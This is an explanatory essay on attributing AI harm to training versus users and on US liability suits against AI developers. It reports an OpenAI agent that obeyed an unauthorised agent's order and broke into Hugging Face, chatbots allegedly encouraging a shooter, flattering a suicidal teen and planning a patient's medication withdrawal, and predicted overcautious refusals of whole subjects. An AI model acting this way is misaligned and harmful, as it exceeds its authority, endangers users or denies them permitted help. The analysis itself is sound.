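There is also no reason to think that reported incidents are typical. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points to NASA's statement that reports to its voluntary incident reporting system can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen. Reports of AI incidents have the same limit. A chatbot's insult to a celebrity will probably end up in a database, but a thousand people who receive slightly bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad.

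### Why blame doesn't divide into shares

Even with perfect records, we could not work out what percentage of harm is due to training and what percentage to people. To see why, suppose 100,000 people each use one AI system for a year. Half of the systems had flawed training. One person in twenty is ill-meaning, and these people are no more likely than others to have a flawed system. The figures in the table are invented.

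| Training | Person | Number of people | Chance of harm | Cases of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Well-meaning | 47,500 | 1% | 475 |
| Flawed | Well-meaning | 47,500 | 20% | 9,500 |
| Sound | Ill-meaning | 2,500 | 30% | 750 |
| Flawed | Ill-meaning | 2,500 | 40% | 1,000 |

Ill will alone is more dangerous than flawed training alone. It raises the chance of harm from 1% to 30% when the system is sound, while flawed training raises it from 1% to 20% when the person means well. Someone who looked only at these chances could reasonably decide to focus on bad people.

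That would be the wrong policy here. There are 11,725 cases of harm, so the overall chance of harm is about 11.7%. It would fall to 2.45% if developers repaired all the flawed training, but only to 10.5% if everyone became well-meaning and the training stayed the same. Flawed training does more damage because it affects half of the people, while ill will affects only a twentieth.

The same chances can also support the opposite policy. If half of the people were ill-meaning and only 5% of the systems had flawed training, the overall chance of harm would be 16.2%. Repairing the training would only reduce it to 15.5%, while removing the ill will would cut it to just under 2%. We therefore can't tell which matters more without knowing how common each is. Laboratory experiments mostly measure the chance of harm under particular conditions, not how common those conditions are.

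Adding up the shares doesn't work either. Flawed training was present in about 90% of the original 11,725 cases and an ill-meaning person in about 15%, which comes to more than 100% because 1,000 cases involved both. Measuring how much harm each remedy prevents doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the order of the remedies. Removing ill will prevents 1,225 cases if it comes first and 1,450 if developers have already repaired the training, and there is no fact about which number gives the true share.

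The example also treats all harms as equally bad, but an ill-meaning person may choose the most damaging act they can, which a flawed system usually won't. If each harm involving an ill-meaning person were more than about six times as bad as the others, removing ill will would do more good than fixing the training. This is a serious reason to worry about bioterrorists even if careless training causes nearly all everyday harm from AI.

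### When systems do what people ask

Repairing the training would also increase the share of the remaining harm that involves ill-meaning people. In the first version of the example, they are involved in 15% of cases before the repair and 61% after it. There are no more of them and they behave no worse, but their share rises because the repair removes cases caused by unintended behaviour.

The effect is stronger if developers improve a system by making it more obedient. Suppose the repaired systems carried out almost any instruction, and the chance of harm from an ill-meaning person rose from 30% to 80%. The overall chance of harm would be 4.95%, twice what it was with the other repair, and ill-meaning people would be involved in four fifths of the cases. A perfectly obedient system would do harm only if someone asked for it, on purpose or by mistake, so the outcome would depend entirely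 on people's aims and judgement. The gun comparison would then be much more accurate than it is now.

An agent that strictly obeyed OpenAI in July would have stayed with its practice program and left Hugging Face alone, but the same agent would have attacked Hugging Face if it had been working for a criminal who told it to. OpenAI expects others to have similarly capable models soon and warns that some people may use them for deliberate attacks. The systems it runs for customers are supposed to block dangerous requests like these, so they sometimes have to disobey.

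It also matters whom a system obeys. The agent that went ahead after reading "GO" was following an order from another agent that had no authority to give it. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That should help prevent a repeat of the July incident, but it does not protect against a harmful order from someone who does have the authority, including someone at the company that trained the model.

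## Who answers for the harm in law?

A person who orders an AI system to commit a crime can go to prison for the result. Whether the company that trained the system must pay damages is mainly a question of civil law, and American courts have only begun to answer it. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States.

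### Negligence, defects and other people's crimes

Many of these cases rely on two kinds of claim. The first, *negligence*, is based on fault. The injured person must show that the company owed them a duty to take care, that it failed in that duty, and that the failure caused the injury.

American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the appliance shop could have connected its chatbot to the list of recalled products for $3,000 a year, and that without the list the chance of a $2 million fire was 1 in 500 each year. The expected loss is $4,000 a year, so a careful shop would have connected the list. The calculation works only if someone could have estimated the chance of a fire beforehand, which is one reason AI cases involve so much argument about what the developer could foresee.

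The second kind of claim, *product liability*, depends less on fault. A manufacturer may have to pay for injuries caused by a defective product during foreseeable use, even if it took care. A product has a *design defect* if its design is unreasonably dangerous, which claimants often try to prove by describing a safer design the company could have used. *Failure to warn* covers dangers the company should have told people about. A *manufacturing defect* is a flaw in one item that isn't part of the design, such as a crack in a bottle. A misaligned model's flaw is also unintended, but every copy has the same weights and so the same flaw. Claimants therefore usually call it a design defect.

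Both kinds of claim require more than passing the but-for test: the harm must also be closely enough connected to what the company did. Lawyers call a cause that meets this condition a *proximate cause*. A deliberate crime by someone else usually breaks the connection, unless it is the kind of crime the company should have guarded against. If a burglar attacks a guest at a hotel with broken locks, the hotel may have to compensate the guest, but the shop that sold the burglar his shoes will not. When a chatbot's user commits a crime, the victims' lawyers have to persuade a court that the chatbot company should have guarded against that kind of crime.

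### What protects a gun maker

A 2005 US law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, gives gun makers and sellers special protection from most civil suits over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Victims can still sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if this led to the harm.

The act also allows some claims about defective guns, but it limits them in a way that comes close to making "guns don't kill people" a rule of law. If someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, the court must treat the shooting as the "sole proximate cause" of the death. A murder victim's family then has no design claim, even if a safer design would have prevented the murder.

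The marketing exception has been more useful to victims. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 argued that Remington's advertising for its rifle broke Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The state's Supreme Court let that claim proceed in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that American gun companies had helped dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying drug cartels. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided and abetted those sales. The Court reasoned that knowing some dealers break the law, and doing too little about it, does not amount to taking part in their crimes.

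No similar statute seems to protect AI developers. The nearest candidate is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. According to Moody's, the credit-rating company, plaintiffs sued social media companies over the 2022 mass shooting at a grocery store in Buffalo, blaming them for recommending racist and violent posts to the gunman. A New York appeals court held that Section 230 protected the companies. But AI companies have generally not used this defence, probably because their own systems help to create the content. Someone suing over a mass shooting may therefore get past the first legal barrier more easily against a chatbot's developer than against the company that made the gun.

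### The shooting at Florida State University

That difference matters in the suits over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two men died and six people were injured. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then 20, who has pleaded not guilty.

The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages before the attack, and that ChatGPT explained how to operate weapons, told him when the campus would be busiest and encouraged his delusions (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that they also say it told him a shooting attracts more national attention if children are among the victims. Survivors, including Reese Gourley, have also sued. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross,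 2026) reported Gourley's suit in August.

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, alleges either that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" or that OpenAI never properly designed it to recognise a threat. The first would be a malfunction and the second a developer's decision. She doesn't have to choose between them, because OpenAI could be liable for either. That helps a family who can't inspect the training, but they could also win without anyone learning which explanation was true.

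OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. In court, it has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. It argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

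The argument about a duty to warn has some merit. American law does not usually require anyone to report a stranger's plans, but in 1976 California's Supreme Court made an exception for therapists whose patients threaten a particular person. ChatGPT discussed Ikner's depression and suggested that he see a therapist, but a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and no comparable relationship with any one of them.

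OpenAI has a harder case to answer over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Gold reports that its staff had flagged the gunman's account internally and that the company didn't alert the police. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised to the town, and seven families have sued. OpenAI can still argue that the conversations did not justify a call to the police, but it can't claim that its staff were unaware of them. Gun makers seldom know this much about an individual customer. Mexico could show only that they knew about illegal sales in general, whereas an AI developer may have a record of what a particular customer asked.

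### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product comes from a case in which the user committed no crime. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead.

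The judge accepted that the app was a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Moody's cites missing age checks and missing ways to report a problem as examples of such defects. The judge reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

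This distinction is easy to apply to an age check, but much harder to apply to the main defect alleged in the claim against Google, that the model seemed too human. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) mentions characters that stuttered to show nervousness and insisted they were real people. Someone designed the system to talk like this, but the talk is also expression, so a later court could treat it as either design or expression.

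The order also shows how responsibility can extend from the deployer to the organisation behind the model. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The judge replied that a company that supplies a part can be liable if the part is defective, or if the company plays a substantial role in integrating the part into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Publishing similar technology alone would not have been enough, but Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google supplied the computing power the app needed.

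The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to Google's research on the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier chatbot that Google had refused to release. This gives companies a reason to avoid studying dangers carefully, since the research can become evidence that they knew. Negligence law reduces that incentive somewhat, because a company that fails to investigate can be liable for what it should have found.

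At this stage of a case, the judge must assume that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true, so the ruling decided only that Garcia's claims were good enough to continue. The judge refused an immediate appeal, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the boy's death. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought such suits might overwhelm the AI industry.

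### From the user's conduct to the design

In another case, OpenAI put more emphasis on the user's conduct. Matt and Maria Raine sued the company in 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and pleaded that, if anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in the Hindustan Times article.

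In a design case, this defence depends heavily on whether the misuse was unforeseeable. A manufacturer generally has to plan for the ways people misuse its product, as carmakers plan for bad drivers. Teenagers in distress will predictably confide in a chatbot, and OpenAI says it was already testing answers about suicide before it released the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Breaking the terms of use may therefore count against a user without making the use unforeseeable. OpenAI could still win if the Raines can't show that a safer design would have changed what happened.

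A design claim moves much of the argument from what the user intended to what the developer could have built instead. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, make an unusually specific design claim. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their allegation that GPT-4o drew up a plan, which no doctor had approved, to take her off her seizure medicine in about 25 days. She died soon after her last dose.

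The family's lawyers rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The rules set a firm limit against reproducing copyrighted text, which users can't override, but give less authority to the guidance on medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to make a firm rule and chose not to make one for prescriptions. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when the article appeared, and its spokesman said the model was no longer available.

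The comparison with copyright doesn't prove that the alternative design would have been better. A ban on all prescription advice would also stop a chatbot from warning someone that two common medicines are dangerous together. And as the earlier research on training shows, writing a firm rule into a document doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Still, the claim identifies a decision that people at OpenAI made and could have made differently, which can't be said of most patterns in a model's weights.

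Companies have little chance of avoiding liability by blaming the model itself. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. He has instead sued OpenAI and its chief executive.

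### Florida's own suit

Uthmeier filed that suit on 1 June 2026. He accuses OpenAI of negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and breaking product liability law, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI*. The case went to federal court in July. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reports the state's attempt to return it to state court. A federal judge sent it back in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

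On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would restrict OpenAI before any trial. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the request's six parts. OpenAI would have to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. It would also have to limit the data it collects from young children, stop presenting ChatGPT as safe or human, and stop using the chatbot to prolong conversations. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) adds that ChatGPT could no longer refer to itself in the first person.

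Uthmeier argues that he only has to show that Florida is substantially likely to win, because he is enforcing a consumer protection statute. An ordinary plaintiff would usually also have to show that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm. He also uses OpenAI's own statements against it, including Altman's calls for caution and the company's reports on the Hugging Face break-in, and argues that the company has asked the government to restrain it.

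This request is less closely connected to the shooting than the families' suits. Ikner was an adult, so a ban on minors would not have affected him, and a halt to new models would leave the current ones in use. The break-in is good evidence that OpenAI has lost control of agents during testing, but it has little bearing on whether ChatGPT should have recognised a future gunman. Florida's claims about marketing have a clearer basis in consumer law. They resemble the claim that worked against Remington, which depended on what the company had told the public, not on proof that it had taken part in a murder.

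OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments should help to set safety standards. In an April statement quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, the company called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool" that was not responsible for the shooting. The court does not seem to have ruled on the injunction by early December. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design put children at risk.

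### Mushrooms and free speech

FIRE objects that most of these suits would punish speech. Its main precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia that wrongly identified them as safe. Both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that they could not sue the publisher for a defective product, because product liability law concerns physical objects, not the ideas in a book. Other courts have reasoned similarly about a role-playing game and video games that families had blamed for deaths.

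The heater advice looks a lot like the encyclopedia's advice on mushrooms. If *Winter* applies, the woman whose kitchen burned could sue the heater's manufacturer for a defective product but probably not the chatbot's developer.

FIRE also argues that an AI developer can't check each reply the way a newspaper can check each sentence before printing it. A developer facing such suits might therefore make its chatbot refuse whole subjects, including medicines and house repairs, where people find chatbots useful. That would be a serious loss, and the families' lawyers have to show that narrower safeguards would work.

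FIRE partly accepts that the comparison with books has limits, saying that a system acting as a companion or carrying out tasks may raise different questions from one that provides information. A chatbot can also answer a particular reader and adapt to what he said yesterday, which an encyclopedia can't do. Judge Conway declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that stage of the case, because the company hadn't explained why words put together by a language model are speech. She did accept that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. Joshi similarly argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

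In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown raises a different objection, about causation. She points out that Ikner could have found the same facts with an internet search, and doubts that a refusal from ChatGPT would have stopped him. His questions about guns and busy times on campus would also have looked innocent individually, mixed in with others about homework and hair. If companies reported every user who asked about such subjects, the police would waste time on harmless people, and users might move to foreign chatbots that report nobody.

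Her point about reporting is strong, because a company that flags too many conversations could miss the dangerous ones. But her argument about internet searches works better against the claim that ChatGPT informed Ikner than against the claim that it encouraged him, since a search engine doesn't exchange thousands of messages with a lonely person. Whether ChatGPT encouraged him depends on transcripts that the two sides describe very differently.

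### Would a statutory duty of care be better?

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that Congress should give chatbot companies a duty of care towards children. The companies would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, test their products for dangers to minors and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires such tests. The group doesn't trust voluntary promises, and says companies kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

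A rule that applies before release has a clear advantage over a lawsuit, which usually begins after someone has been hurt. It also works when a company has run out of money or no longer exists, when the threat of damages does little to restrain it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the company's technology to survive under licence, with Disney opening the bidding at $20 million. A vague duty could still lead to the overcautious chatbots that FIRE predicts, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how precisely Congress defines a reasonable precaution.

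Several proposals would change who is liable. Of two Senate bills from 2025, the AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue over their design, while the RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over errors made with AI by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published enough about how their systems work. Neither appears to have become law. Florida's Senate passed an "AI Bill of Rights" with parental controls, but the House resisted it, and in September Uthmeier called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* notes that President Trump wants a single, light national standard instead of 50 state ones.

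Twenty-one prosecutors wrote to AI companies on 3 December to ask for changes without waiting for legislation, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They want chatbots to switch to a crisis procedure when a user mentions guns and shows violent intent, and they want human reviewers to read those conversations and refer serious threats to the police. The prosecutors treat the user as the source of the danger and the developer as best placed to notice it.

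### What a verdict would tell us about causes

If one of the Florida families wins, that would establish that OpenAI breached a legal duty and that the breach contributed enough to the death for the law to count it as a cause. OpenAI can be liable without being the main cause, since several defendants can be liable for the same death. A civil jury needs to find only that the claim is more likely true than not.

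Even a jury's percentages of fault would not measure how much each party caused the harm. If a court awarded a family $10 million and the jury assigned 90% of the blame to the gunman and 10% to the chatbot's developer, the amount the developer paid would depend on which liability rule applied.

| Legal rule | Developer pays |
|---|---|
| Each party pays for its own share of the fault | $1 million |
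| A careless party can't pass blame to the criminal it should have guarded against | $10 million |
| The crime counts as the sole legal cause, as in design claims against gun makers | Nothing |

Florida has used the first two rules. Its courts normally divide damages by fault, but in 1997 the state's Supreme Court applied the second rule in a case about a shooting in a store's car park. In 2023 the legislature told juries to count the criminal's fault in suits against owners of commercial property. The change affected how much those owners might have to pay without changing what causes shootings.

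There are good reasons to make a party pay even if it wasn't the main cause of the harm. It may have been able to prevent the harm cheaply, or be the only one with insurance. Strict product liability can even make a company pay for harm it could not have predicted. This deals with the practical side of the responsibility gap by compensating the victim whether or not anyone deserves blame.

Lawsuits can still help answer the causal question, because each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. The families' lawyers may therefore see training records and test results that OpenAI has never published. Companies can avoid much of this disclosure by winning an early dismissal or settling. Garcia's case ended before a trial could test how Google's model and Character.AI's design had each contributed to her son's death.
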